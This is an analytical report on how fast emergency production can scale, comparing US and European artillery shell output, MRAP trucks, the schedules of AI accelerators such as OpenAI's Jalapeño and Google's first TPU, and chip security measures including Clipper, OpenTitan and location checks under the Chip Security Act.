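If everything goes to plan, the Army will reach its target about three years late. It expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 rounds a month by December 2027, but the plants will not have enough shell bodies to fill that many.

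### Filling plants, explosives and propellant

A later production step, as well as the supply of steel bodies, was probably limiting shell output in early 2026. The military news site Task & Purpose reports that two factories were making enough parts for 46,000 rounds a month in March, 10,000 more than the number of complete rounds produced. The inspector general found that the Army had also missed its goal for filling and packing capacity.

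Filling plants are fairly cheap. The Army invested $36 million in one that opened in Parsons, Kansas, in April 2026 and can fill 12,000 shells a month at full capacity (Chambers, 2026, *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*). But the plant opened four years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a new plant needs time to reach full capacity.

The main explosive in the shells is TNT. The Army has awarded a $435 million contract for a new TNT factory, again without competition. The contractor, which was still setting up the factory in 2026, began as the American offshoot of the Turkish company Repkon. It has since changed its name and says it is entirely separate from Repkon.

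Propellant is the powder that burns behind a shell and drives it out of the gun. Preparations for a propelling-charge factory in Latvia began in 2024, and its planners expected production to start in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Němci postavili obří továrnu na dělostřelecké granáty za rekordních 15 měsíců*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz. The European Union set up a €500 million programme to expand ammunition production, and European Commission (2025) lists propellants, explosives, shells and testing capacity among the bottlenecks the programme addresses. Testing is on the list because manufacturers have to prove that shells from new production lines work.

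Howitzer barrels can also run short, because firing wears them out and only one American plant, Watervliet Arsenal in New York, makes new ones. Ukraine's demand for barrels for just one type of howitzer was more than 30 a month, according to a 2024 budget document. Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Army was still looking for additional makers that could produce up to ten a month within three years. If the shell factories reach their target, barrels could become the next limit on how many rounds an army can fire.

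### Europe's expansion

European output seems to have grown faster. A European commissioner put the starting figure at 300,000 shells a year, though *EU supplied to Kiev about 1.6 mln munitions since early 2025* (2025), from the Russian state news agency TASS, dates it to 2022 in one place and 2023 in another. The European Commission put capacity at one million a year in January 2024. In February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said production had passed two million, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026).

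Two million shells a year is about 167,000 a month, more than four times the American rate. These figures need more caution than the American ones because they come from officials responsible for the policy and mix production capacity with actual output.

Individual factories give a better idea of how long expansion takes. Rheinmetall, a German arms company, opened a shell plant at Unterlüß in August 2025. UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* (2026) reports that construction took a record 15 months, but Centrum.cz dates the ground-breaking to February 2024, 18 months before the opening. The plant should make 140,000 shells in 2026 and reach its full capacity of 350,000 a year in 2027, about three years after work began.

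Rheinmetall has not repeated this speed elsewhere, despite its recent experience of building a shell factory. It signed contracts for a Lithuanian plant in November 2024 and expects production there to start in mid-2027. Its planned factory in Ukraine faces shutdown after more than two and a half years without making a shell, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall's planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026).

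France's plan to expand shell production shows how much can depend on a single supplier. The country made 30,000 shells in 2022 and now makes 60,000 a year. In November 2026 it announced a plan to reach 150,000 in 2029. *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that the plan pays for a new explosives facility and two new machining units. But Forges de Tarbes, the only French company that can make the hollow steel shell bodies, had gone into receivership on 26 October, and the government was discussing a takeover with four manufacturers.

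Companies have also been reluctant to expand without long-term orders. A shell factory has few other customers in peacetime, so an investor who pays for one during a war risks owning an idle plant when it ends. In December 2024 Kubilius said that Europe could not significantly increase weapons production for Ukraine without long-term contracts, which were then lacking (Diakonov, 2024, *EU to increase artillery shell production to 2 million in 2025*). He also expected output to reach two million shells in 2025, so the shortage of contracts evidently did not stop projects already under way, and it probably had more effect on plans for later years. France is trying to address this by sharing the cost of its factory expansion with the manufacturer and ordering 50,000 shells for delivery in 2029 and 2030.

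### Why trucks came faster than shells

Both programmes had urgent political backing, billions of dollars and an existing product, but they differed most clearly in the factories available to them. Companies that built commercial trucks or military vehicles already had assembly lines, trained workers and suppliers of engines and axles that they could use to make MRAPs. Hardly any civilian factory can forge a shell body or fill it with TNT. American shell production had also shrunk during decades when the armed forces relied more on bombs and drones.

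Priority ratings and money could do more to speed up MRAP production than shell production. A DX rating could redirect existing steel from less urgent orders to an MRAP factory, and money could bring in more truck makers within months. For shells, much of the money had to go first into buildings and specialised machines, and a priority rating could not speed up orders at factories that had not been built.

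Differences between the products also mattered. The Pentagon could accept imperfect MRAPs because one with poor handling could still protect troops while engineers worked on a fix. A cracked or misshapen shell body is useless and could endanger the gun crew. MRAP production peaked at about 1,400 trucks a month, which was enough, while the Army wanted 100,000 shells every month for years.

Management also explains part of the difference. The Marine Corps bought four vehicles from each of nine companies and tested them before it ordered thousands. At Mesquite, the Army ordered three identical, unproven production lines from one contractor before any of them had made an acceptable part. GAO had praised the MRAP programme for, among other things, using proven technology and making companies compete, and the Mesquite project did neither. Buying one line first, or paying for a conventional line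 alongside it, might have exposed the fault while the Army still had time to expand another plant.

Better management would not have filled the whole gap. Even if Mesquite had reached its planned 30,000 shell bodies a month on time, they would still have needed explosives, propellant and filling plants that were not yet ready. AI chips also come from a few specialised factories, so a crash programme for governed accelerators would start with little of the spare capacity that the truck makers had.

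## AI chips: how long they take and the fastest recent case

An AI accelerator starts as a set of computer files, which engineers can change in an afternoon. After tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, a change can add months. OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, reached tape-out unusually fast. OpenAI (2026) says that it and the chip company Broadcom took nine months to get there from the initial design. Most of the chips are due about two years after tape-out.

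### From specification to finished layout

Architects decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory it needs and how data will travel between the parts. Logic designers then write code that describes what each circuit does on every tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers simulate the code, including with difficult inputs, and compare the results with the specification. In physical design, software converts the code into logic gates, places them on the chip and routes the wires between them, while engineers fix whatever breaks the factory's rules or runs too slowly. The engineers then release the finished layout, a step called tape-out.

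At Princeton, Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, in *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (2023), built a public model of the whole schedule. In simplified form:

time to market = design + layout + fabrication + packaging

The user supplies the design term, which includes early verification, because design time is hard to estimate from the kind of chip. A large chip may consist of one small core copied many times, while a much smaller one may take many attempts to get right.

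Layout is easier to model. The work depends on the number of unique transistors, since engineers lay out a repeated block once and then copy it. Apple's A11 phone processor has 4.3 billion transistors, but Ning and colleagues estimate that moving it to a new manufacturing process would require new layout for only about 514 million of them. AI accelerators are also repetitive, so adding a small security circuit to an existing one should require little new layout.

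Checking the altered chip could take much longer than designing the new circuit. Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that changing one line of code can greatly affect the layout and timing if that line controls a signal that runs to many parts of the chip. A licence check that can shut down the whole accelerator would probably involve such signals.

Designers also have to choose a foundry (a company that makes chips for others) and one of its manufacturing processes well before tape-out, because the layout's building blocks are specific to both. So in an emergency, a firm could not simply send its finished design to whichever factory had room.

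### Masks, layers and hot lots

The foundry turns the layout into masks, plates that carry the patterns a lithography machine projects onto the silicon wafer. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for an AI chip, puts this step at two to three months for the most advanced processes. Much of that time goes into computing how to distort each pattern so that it prints correctly. Wang writes that Nvidia, the foundry TSMC and the design-software firm Synopsys reported speeding up some of these calculations 40 to 60 times, which can shorten mask-making but not wafer production.

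Chipmakers build circuits on a wafer in layers, and they must finish each layer before starting the next. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, expose the film, etch or deposit material, and then clean and measure the result. In the Princeton model, a batch of about 25 wafers takes 12 weeks on older processes and 20 weeks on the 5-nanometre process, the most advanced one the model covers. The Semiconductor Industry Association gave similar figures in 2021, with an average of about 12 weeks and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

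The minimum comes from simple arithmetic:

fabrication time = number of mask layers × average time per layer

An advanced chip has roughly 80 mask layers, and a common industry rule of thumb is that each takes 1 to 1.5 days. The table uses 1.5 days for an ordinary batch. The other two rates are illustrative assumptions, because foundries keep their actual figures private.

| Batch | Days per layer | Time for 80 layers |
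|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 120 days, or 17 weeks |
| Hot lot | 0.8 | 64 days, or 9 weeks |
| No waiting at all | 0.5 | 40 days, or 6 weeks |

An ordinary batch of wafers spends much of its time waiting, because the machines are so expensive that managers keep work queued to avoid idle time. A hot lot goes to the front of each queue, which saves eight weeks in this example. Even without queues, the wafers would need about six weeks of processing, and extra money or staff would hardly change that.

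Hot lots also work only while they are rare. A foundry can rush a few dozen wafers through to give a customer early samples. If it rushed a large part of its output, the hot lots would wait behind one another and everyone else's wafers would take longer. So hot lots can deliver the first chips sooner, but they do little to speed up production in large volumes.

### First silicon and respins

After fabrication, workers cut the wafer into individual pieces of silicon called dies, test them and package the good ones. An AI accelerator shares its package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Ning and colleagues allow six weeks for testing and packaging, plus extra time for larger orders and more complicated packages.

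Engineers then power up the first samples and look for faults, a stage called bring-up. Jalapeño had been in bring-up for about three months when SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, described the chip in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). Engineers can work around some faults in software or by disabling a broken feature, but others require a respin.

A respin of every layer requires new masks, another trip through the factory and new packages. Based on the figures above for an advanced process, that adds eight to nine months, plus the time to find the fault and check the correction. Fixing a fault in the wiring, which forms the upper layers, is faster because the factory can leave the transistors below unchanged and replace only some of the masks. Firms often hold back a few half-finished wafers so that a correction to the wiring can skip the early layers.

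Nvidia had to correct its Blackwell GPU in 2024 because too few of the chips on each wafer were usable. In August it told investors that it had changed a mask to improve the yield, without needing to change the chip's functions. The technology news site The Information had reported earlier that month that the flaw would delay large shipments by at least three months. Nvidia wrote down the value of low-yielding chips it had already made, and volume production started in the quarter that began in late October, about a quarter later than planned. It sold $11 billion of Blackwell products that quarter. The delay was short by the standards of hardware programmes, but Nvidia was the world's most experienced designer of AI chips, had its supplier's full attention, and only had to fix the yield. Correcting a flaw in how a chip behaves could easily take longer.

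Respins are common. In a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group, cited by Wang, only 14% of projects for custom chips and other integrated circuits succeeded with their first silicon, and 75% ran late. The survey, sponsored by a vendor of design software, covers many kinds of chips, so the rate for AI accelerators may differ. Still, assuming that the first version will work is probably optimistic.

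Wang's formula for the expected delivery time adds the delay from each possible setback, weighted by its probability:

expected time = time if the first version works + (chance of a respin × delay from a respin)

If a respin adds eight months, the survey's failure rate of 86% implies an expected delay of almost seven months. If one more month of verification reduced the chance of a respin to 60%, the expected delay would fall to just under five months, and the chips would be ready about a month sooner on average, even after counting the extra month. Cutting verification in a crisis could therefore easily delay the chips, though it is tempting because verification produces nothing visible.

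### Qualification and the production ramp

Once a sample chip works, engineers still have to show that it runs reliably at different temperatures and voltages, that its boards and racks work, and that the factory can make every unit to the same standard. Meta, for example, takes its data-centre hardware through engineering, design and production validation before mass production, according to @Scale (2025), an engineering conference site. Each round uses hardware closer to the final version, so a fault in the last round can still delay the launch.

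The table collects the durations for a new chip on an advanced process.

| Stage | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Design, verification and layout | 9 months for Jalapeño, usually longer | OpenAI |
| Masks | 2 to 3 months | *ZettaLith* |
| Wafer fabrication | up to 20 weeks | Ning and colleagues |
| Packaging and testing | at least 6 weeks | Ning and colleagues |
| Bring-up | 3 months for Jalapeño by August 2026 | Shan and colleagues |
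| Full respin, if needed | 8 to 9 months | Masks, fabrication and packaging combined |
| Volume ramp | about a year for Jalapeño | Shan and colleagues |

The stages overlap, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. For instance, a foundry can start on the lowest layers before the last masks are ready, and a firm can order volume wafers while still testing samples.

Negele, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* (2025), concluded that GPUs could probably get from tape-out to mass production even faster on existing manufacturing processes if design firms spent more than now makes commercial sense. The study's time estimates assume that the factory process already exists, so the conclusion does not extend to inventing a new one.

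At-risk manufacturing, the clearest case of paying for speed, could save most of the 20 weeks that the main batch would otherwise spend in the factory after approval. An advanced wafer costs about $20,000 by a common outside estimate, so starting 10,000 of them early would put $200 million at risk. A company selling chips may decide that saving a few months isn't worth that risk, but a government facing an emergency might well accept it, as the American government did with Covid-19 vaccines.

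### Capacity at the foundry and beyond

Once a chip works, the number of wafers the foundry can spare becomes more important than the time each one takes. In the Princeton model:

fabrication time = (wafers ahead in the queue ÷ wafers per month) + (wafers ordered ÷ wafers per month) + time for one batch

The number of wafers to order depends on the yield, the share of dies that work. AI accelerators do badly here because they are so large. If a wafer has defects scattered over it, a big die is more likely to contain one. Ning and colleagues use this formula:

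yield = (1 + A × D ÷ 3)^(−3)

A is the area of the die in square centimetres, D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and the 3 reflects how far defects tend to cluster. If D is 0.1, a die the size of the A11 (0.88 square centimetres) has a yield of 92%, and an accelerator die of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 49%. The accelerator die is close to the largest that lithography machines can print in one exposure. Designers reduce the loss by including spare circuits and selling chips with a few faulty circuits switched off, as OpenAI does with Jalapeño.

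With 60 dies per wafer and a 49% yield, each wafer gives about 30 good chips, so a million accelerators would require roughly 33,000 wafers. Ning and colleagues used company reports from 2022 to estimate TSMC's output on its 5-nanometre process at 97,000 wafers a month. A customer with a tenth of that capacity would wait about three and a half months for its wafers, in addition to the 20 weeks it takes to make a single batch. Doubling the customer's share would save less than two months, and other customers would have to give up that capacity.

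Waiting for a production slot can take longer than production itself. The Princeton model normally sets this wait to zero, so its results are best cases for a given design. During the chip shortage that began in 2020, lead times almost doubled. In a crisis, a foundry could move governed accelerators to the front of the queue, but this would not raise total output. New chip factories take three to four years to build, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

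Memory and packaging can also limit chip production. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño's memory transfers 15.4 terabytes a second. At the speed they report for each connection, that implies six stacks of HBM per chip, so a million chips would need six million stacks. TSMC joins the memory to the processor with an advanced packaging process called CoWoS, for which demand has at times exceeded supply. As with artillery shells, the scarcest part limits output, so extra wafers don't increase production when memory is short.

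Jalapeño competes for all of this with Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which uses the same TSMC process, memory generation and packaging. So a governed accelerator that replaces an existing one can take over its wafers, memory and packaging, and a government would not have to wait for new factories. But the government would have to persuade or compel the chip companies to give up sales of the old version during the changeover.

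### Google's first TPU

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) set the earlier standard for speed. Google designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017). It entered the company's data centres in 2015. Google wanted the chip quickly because it feared that it would need far more computing power if its users began relying on voice recognition.

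Several choices made this possible. The TPU could run trained neural networks but not train them. Google used a then well-established 28-nanometre process and ordinary memory instead of HBM. It put the chip on a card that fitted into a disk-drive slot in its existing servers, so it did not need a new rack. The first silicon also worked well enough to ship without a respin, which was partly luck.

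The old process probably shortened fabrication by months. In the Princeton model, fabrication takes 12 weeks on older processes and 20 on 5 nanometres, and layout also takes less work on older processes. Ning and colleagues compared how long it would take to make 10 million copies of the A11 on different processes and found that 28 nanometres was fastest. An accelerator made on that process today would be far behind its competitors, but an older process could be a sensible choice for a small security chip that sits next to an accelerator, because it does not need the latest transistors.

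### Jalapeño's calendar

Jalapeño is a much bigger undertaking than the first TPU. Its main die is about as large as lithography allows, and it uses TSMC's 3-nanometre technology and the newest type of HBM. A full rack holds 128 chips. OpenAI intends Jalapeño, like the first TPU, for running models (inference), not training them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About April 2024 | OpenAI starts working with Broadcom, on Altman's account |
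| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the design team |
| About February 2025 | Initial design begins, counting back nine months from tape-out |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and Broadcom announce their partnership |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the laboratory, judging by three months of bring-up |
| June 2026 | OpenAI unveils the chip |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results; a revised chip is already in the factory |
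| End of 2026 | First deployment planned |
| End of 2027 | Most of the planned output |

The companies differ mainly over which dates to count. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out and believes this is the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced, high-performance chip of this type. Shan and colleagues count from the first hiring and get about 16 months. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the work with Broadcom had begun about 18 months earlier, according to Virginia Business. Counting from that start would give about 19 months to tape-out.

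OpenAI's announcement gives two different end points for the nine months. The summary at the top describes the chip as "developed from design to production in nine months", but in the text below, the nine months end at tape-out. OpenAI had only engineering samples when it published the announcement, seven months after tape-out.

The next table gives the months between each possible start and three possible finishes.

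| Start | To tape-out | To first planned deployment | To most of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with Broadcom, April 2024 | 19 | 32 | 44 |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | 16 | 29 | 41 |
| Initial design, February 2025 | 9 | 22 | 34 |

The nine-month design phase takes up 22% of the 41 months between OpenAI's first hiring and the date it expects to have most of its chips. If the design had taken twice as long, the whole programme would have taken 50 months. The fast design was an achievement, but it shortened the schedule by less than a fifth. The first TPU reached users in 15 months, compared with a planned 22 for OpenAI's chip, although Google's chip was much simpler.

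Jalapeño reached the laboratory roughly six months after tape-out, close to the Princeton model's estimate of twenty weeks for fabrication and six for packaging. Mask-making would normally have added more time, so the foundry either began work before all the masks were finished, rushed the first wafers through as hot lots, or did both.

OpenAI saved time by leaving difficult work to companies that had done it before. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design itself with help from Broadcom. Broadcom also supplied its existing networking chips, and the manufacturer Celestica handled boards and racks. For the processors that manage each tray of accelerators, OpenAI chose an established AMD product over a newer one from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*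 reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, described the choice as a way to reduce risk and design fast.

### From samples to service

When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership, they planned to start deployment in the second half of 2026 and deploy 10 gigawatts of equipment by the end of 2029, according to OpenAI (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI still planned to start by the end of the year, but production qualification was continuing and the software was still maturing, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

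Tom's Hardware wrote that the chip was already "being deployed internally". Shan and colleagues, who visited the laboratory, said it would be some time before OpenAI had anything beyond engineering samples. Both could be true if OpenAI was using those samples for its own work. The company was also collecting reliability data with data-centre operators and expected to keep doing so until January 2027.

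On 1 December 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI was in talks about a larger installation, of about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips, in a data centre owned by SB Energy. Reuters could not verify the report. A system of 128 chips needs about 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power at most 240,000 chips, and fewer after allowing for cooling. SB Energy was still discussing loans to build out the site. There was no public sign by then that Jalapeño had begun serving customers at scale.

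Nvidia's Rubin is a useful comparison because it taped out in October 2025, a month before OpenAI's Jalapeño. The first Rubin systems were starting to ship to customers in late August 2026, ten months after tape-out, while OpenAI's first deployment was due about 13 months after Jalapeño's tape-out. Nvidia has launched many generations of accelerators and has long-standing arrangements with suppliers, while Jalapeño was OpenAI's first accelerator. Shan and colleagues found OpenAI ahead on software, so the longer gap is probably due more to manufacturing and qualification.

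The revised Jalapeño also shows that a respin can improve a chip that already works. The first version worked well enough for OpenAI to publish its results, and the second should deliver about 25% more computing for the same power. OpenAI sent the second version to the factory before the first was in service, which kept the revision from adding its full length to the schedule. A programme for governed accelerators could plan for a second version in the same way.

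### What AI contributed to the design

OpenAI credits part of the speed to its own models, which it says explored possible circuits and shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published in November 2026, reports that OpenAI's engineers began using the o3-mini model on Jalapeño in early 2025. The team estimates that changes proposed by models reduced the area of the basic circuit cells by about 13% in the vector unit, which performs many calculations in parallel, and by 10% in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

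These improvements held up in manufactured chips, but they were mostly in area, power and performance rather than development time. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much longer than nine months the same team would have taken without AI.

OpenAI says its model improved parts of AMD's main GPU design by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area, which it describes as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. The model ran Synopsys software to check that each rewritten circuit still behaved as before, and AMD included some of the changes in a design that it sent for manufacturing. OpenAI's comparison covers only the pace of improvement in selected circuits, so it doesn't show that AMD can finish a whole chip in less than half the time.

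OpenAI's short schedule is, on its own, weak evidence that AI is speeding up chip design, although Shan and colleagues treat it as evidence. They also mention the money OpenAI spent, its pragmatic decisions and its talented team, any of which could explain much of the speed. A decade earlier, Google went from design to deployment in 15 months without language models.

Wang lists larger claims from other companies, including Synopsys's claim of reaching validated circuit code up to 50 times faster and the design-software firm Cadence's claim that one checking cycle shrank from five weeks to less than a day. These are vendors' figures for particular tasks, with different starting points and different standards for what counts as finished, so multiplying them together would not show how much faster a whole chip could be developed.

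Wang used a hypothetical project to estimate how much such gains might shorten development as a whole. The shares and speed-ups below are his assumptions, not measurements.

| Stage | Share of original time | Assumed speed-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and circuit code | 15% | 4 times | 3.8% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2 times | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 times | 16.0% |
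| Fabrication and assembly | 20% | 1.03 times | 19.4% |
| Testing and qualifying the chip | 10% | 1.2 times | 8.3% |
| Extra record-keeping and approval | none | none | 3.0% |

The total is 68% of the original time, a saving of 32%. Even if AI made the first two stages instantaneous, the remaining stages would still take half the original time. The gain could be larger if AI also prevented respins, though Wang notes that nobody has yet shown that it does.

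Using AI for verification poses a particular risk for security features. Wang warns that a model that misinterprets a requirement may build the wrong circuit and then write tests that the circuit passes. Using several models does not necessarily help, because they may all make the same mistake. A licence check with a missing requirement would then pass every test, and the flaw would go unnoticed until an attacker exploited it.

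## Security checks built into chips: Clipper, OpenTitan and the Chip Security Act

A government that relies on a licence or location check in a chip has to trust that the chip's owner cannot defeat it, and the owner has to trust that the feature does nothing else. In 1993 the American government announced Clipper, a security chip that already worked, but it had abandoned the chip about three years later. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, took roughly six years to go from its public launch to its planned first use in a product. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would save time by relying mostly on functions that AI chips already have.

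### Clipper

On 16 April 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Police with legal authority to tap a line could collect both halves and decrypt the call.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic intelligence, had developed the chip before the announcement. In the summer of 1993 five outside experts examined the chip's secret encryption algorithm and reported no significant weakness. The government adopted the system as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a design flaw in the access mechanism, which the experts' report on the algorithm had not covered. The flaw could let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out.

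Clipper was already in trouble by then. Civil liberties groups had objected from the start to the government holding the keys, and tens of thousands of people signed a petition against the plan. Because the algorithm was secret, independent researchers could not check it. Manufacturers expected foreign customers to avoid a product the US government could listen in on, and anyone who disliked Clipper could use other encryption. By 1996 officials had moved on to other proposals. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*.

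The Center opposes the Chip Security Act and presents Clipper as a warning against it. The comparison is loose, since Clipper was designed to give the government access to private calls, while a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is. Buyers of AI chips also have fewer alternatives than buyers of encrypted phones had. But Clipper does show that a government can have finished hardware and still be far from a useful system, since its design was complete on the first day and a useful system never followed.

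### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is a root of trust, a small chip that checks a machine's firmware each time it starts and protects its secret keys. Google already used a private design of this kind, called Titan, in its servers. In November 2019, Google launched OpenTitan with several partners so that anyone could inspect and reuse the design. The non-profit engineering company lowRISC, based in Cambridge, England, manages the project.

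| Date | Event | Months since launch |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Google and its partners launch the project | 0 |
| June 2023 | Engineers freeze the circuit code for the first samples | 43 |
| February 2024 | The partners announce that they have tested working silicon | 51 |
| Early 2025 | Google says that Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, is making production chips | about 63 |
| Later in 2025 | Planned first commercial use, in Chromebook laptops | up to 73 |

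The circuit code alone took 43 months to reach the freeze. OpenAI took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, although an AI accelerator is a much larger chip.

Much of OpenTitan's development time went into checking. The engineers ran tens of thousands of automated tests a night and added circuits to resist physical attack. They also had to write start-up code that the factory builds permanently into the silicon, so mistakes in it can't be patched. They treated the first chips as engineering samples and then prepared a revised version for production, so the plan included a second manufacturing run.

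A crash programme could develop a chip like this in less than six years. The OpenTitan partners were not working under an emergency, and they had to agree on a common design and document it well enough for outsiders to use. A new programme could start from that published design. Its engineers would still have to connect it to an accelerator and test the two together, because even a sound security chip is little help if the accelerator can run without it.

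### Certification

Governments and banks often refuse to buy security products without a certificate from an independent laboratory. FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and store keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a joint office of the two governments reviews the laboratory's report. The process commonly takes one to two years, much of it spent waiting for the government's review. To reduce the backlog, the office has issued interim certificates, which require a lighter review and expire sooner.

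Common Criteria is an international standard for a wider range of products, from operating systems to the chips in bank cards. The maker states what the product should protect and against whom, and the laboratory checks those statements to a chosen level of rigour. An evaluation usually takes six months to two years, and higher levels take longer.

A firm can get some of this work done during development by giving the laboratory its design documents early. Priority would also help where the delay comes from waiting in a queue. But each certificate applies to a particular version of a product, so the laboratory may have to repeat part of the work after a late change. A company could also hold a FIPS 140-3 certificate for the part of a chip that stores its keys even if the licence check that uses those keys was badly flawed.

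A certificate also gives assurance only against the kinds of attacker it assumes. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on current processors' confidential-computing features, which are meant to protect data even from the machine's operator.

### Why security testing has no natural end

Most qualification tests measure how often something fails in ordinary use. If a product goes through n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about:

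3 ÷ n

Gunners would have needed to fire three million proximity fuzes without a muzzle burst to confirm that the fuzes met the US Navy's wartime limit of one burst per million. That is more fuzes than the programme used in all its testing, but the number is known in advance. A vaccine trial also has a defined endpoint, which it reaches once enough volunteers have fallen ill and the safety follow-up is complete.

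The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use, but an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that the trials missed, so a million successful tests would be very weak evidence that a chip is secure. Suppose a licence check wrongly accepts one particular number out of 2^64 possibilities. Testers trying a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all, so a year of testing would almost certainly miss the mistake. Somebody who studies the circuit might spot it in a day, and could then exploit it on every chip of that design.

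Testers therefore have to search as an attacker would, and they cannot know when they have found everything. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) describes how wide the search can be. The agency's catalogue for custom chips covers only deliberate interference during development and manufacture, yet it has 18 categories, including interference with design software and with circuits licensed from other companies. Checking the finished chip would be too late to address some of these.

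Common Criteria laboratories score an attack by how long it takes and by the skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. A product passes if the laboratory finds no workable attack below a set score. This gives the test an end, but the result covers only attackers with limited means. A government could spend much more than the laboratory did and keep trying for years after the chip went on sale.

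More money speeds up the search for flaws, because several independent teams will usually find them sooner than one. But in a crisis there is no time to gather the evidence that comes from years of exposure to real attackers. A government in a hurry has to decide when to stop looking and accept the remaining risk, much as the FDA did when it authorised vaccines with two months of safety data.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

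The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smugglers, a narrower purpose than that of most proposals for governed accelerators. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In a typical case, a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on to China.

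One way to catch this is the timing test, in which a trusted server measures how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. Each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 150 kilometres between the server and the chip. For example, a server in Singapore might check a chip that should be in a nearby data centre. If the reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. A chip in Guangzhou, in southern China, would be about 2,600 kilometres away and could not reply in less than about 17 milliseconds.

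The test always overestimates the distance to an honest chip, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. A test from a server in Singapore might therefore be unable to rule out that a chip correctly located in northern Vietnam is across the border in China. The remedy is to put servers close to the data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate that this would take 100 to 500 servers worldwide, at about $25,000 a year each.

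That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its earlier paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, put the cost of a software-only system at under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, presumably for a smaller system. Renting space on existing cloud servers, as one demonstration did, could also lower the cost. All of these sums are trivial compared with the value of the chips.

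Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals do not reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. IAPS argues that the timing method is precise enough for export controls and much harder to spoof.

### What firmware can add to existing chips

The timing test needs a chip that can prove its identity, which recent AI chips can already do. Each holds a secret key that it uses to sign a statement, called an attestation, of what the chip is and what software it runs. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is built into its processors. (The institute helps fund Transformer's publisher.) Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

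So a company could add the check through a firmware update, even to chips that customers have already installed. IAPS thought this might take as little as six months. Critics of the bill replied that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. Both estimates are plausible, because the first is for a firmware update and the second is for redesigning the chip.

Firmware cannot add a tamper-resistant casing or better protection for the key. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, and that such hardware would require much more research. It argues that software and firmware checks would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to falsify the location of thousands of chips at once. Licensing is further off than location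 checks. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* says some mechanisms may need years of research before anyone can build them securely, so it proposes staggered deadlines.

Better hardware would not remove some limits of location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that a chip in a Singapore data centre could be serving Google or a Chinese shell company. The reply time is the same in either case. A smuggler can also keep a chip disconnected from the trusted servers. The missing reply is suspicious, but an inspector then has to find out whether the chip is in China or broken.

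### How the deadlines grew

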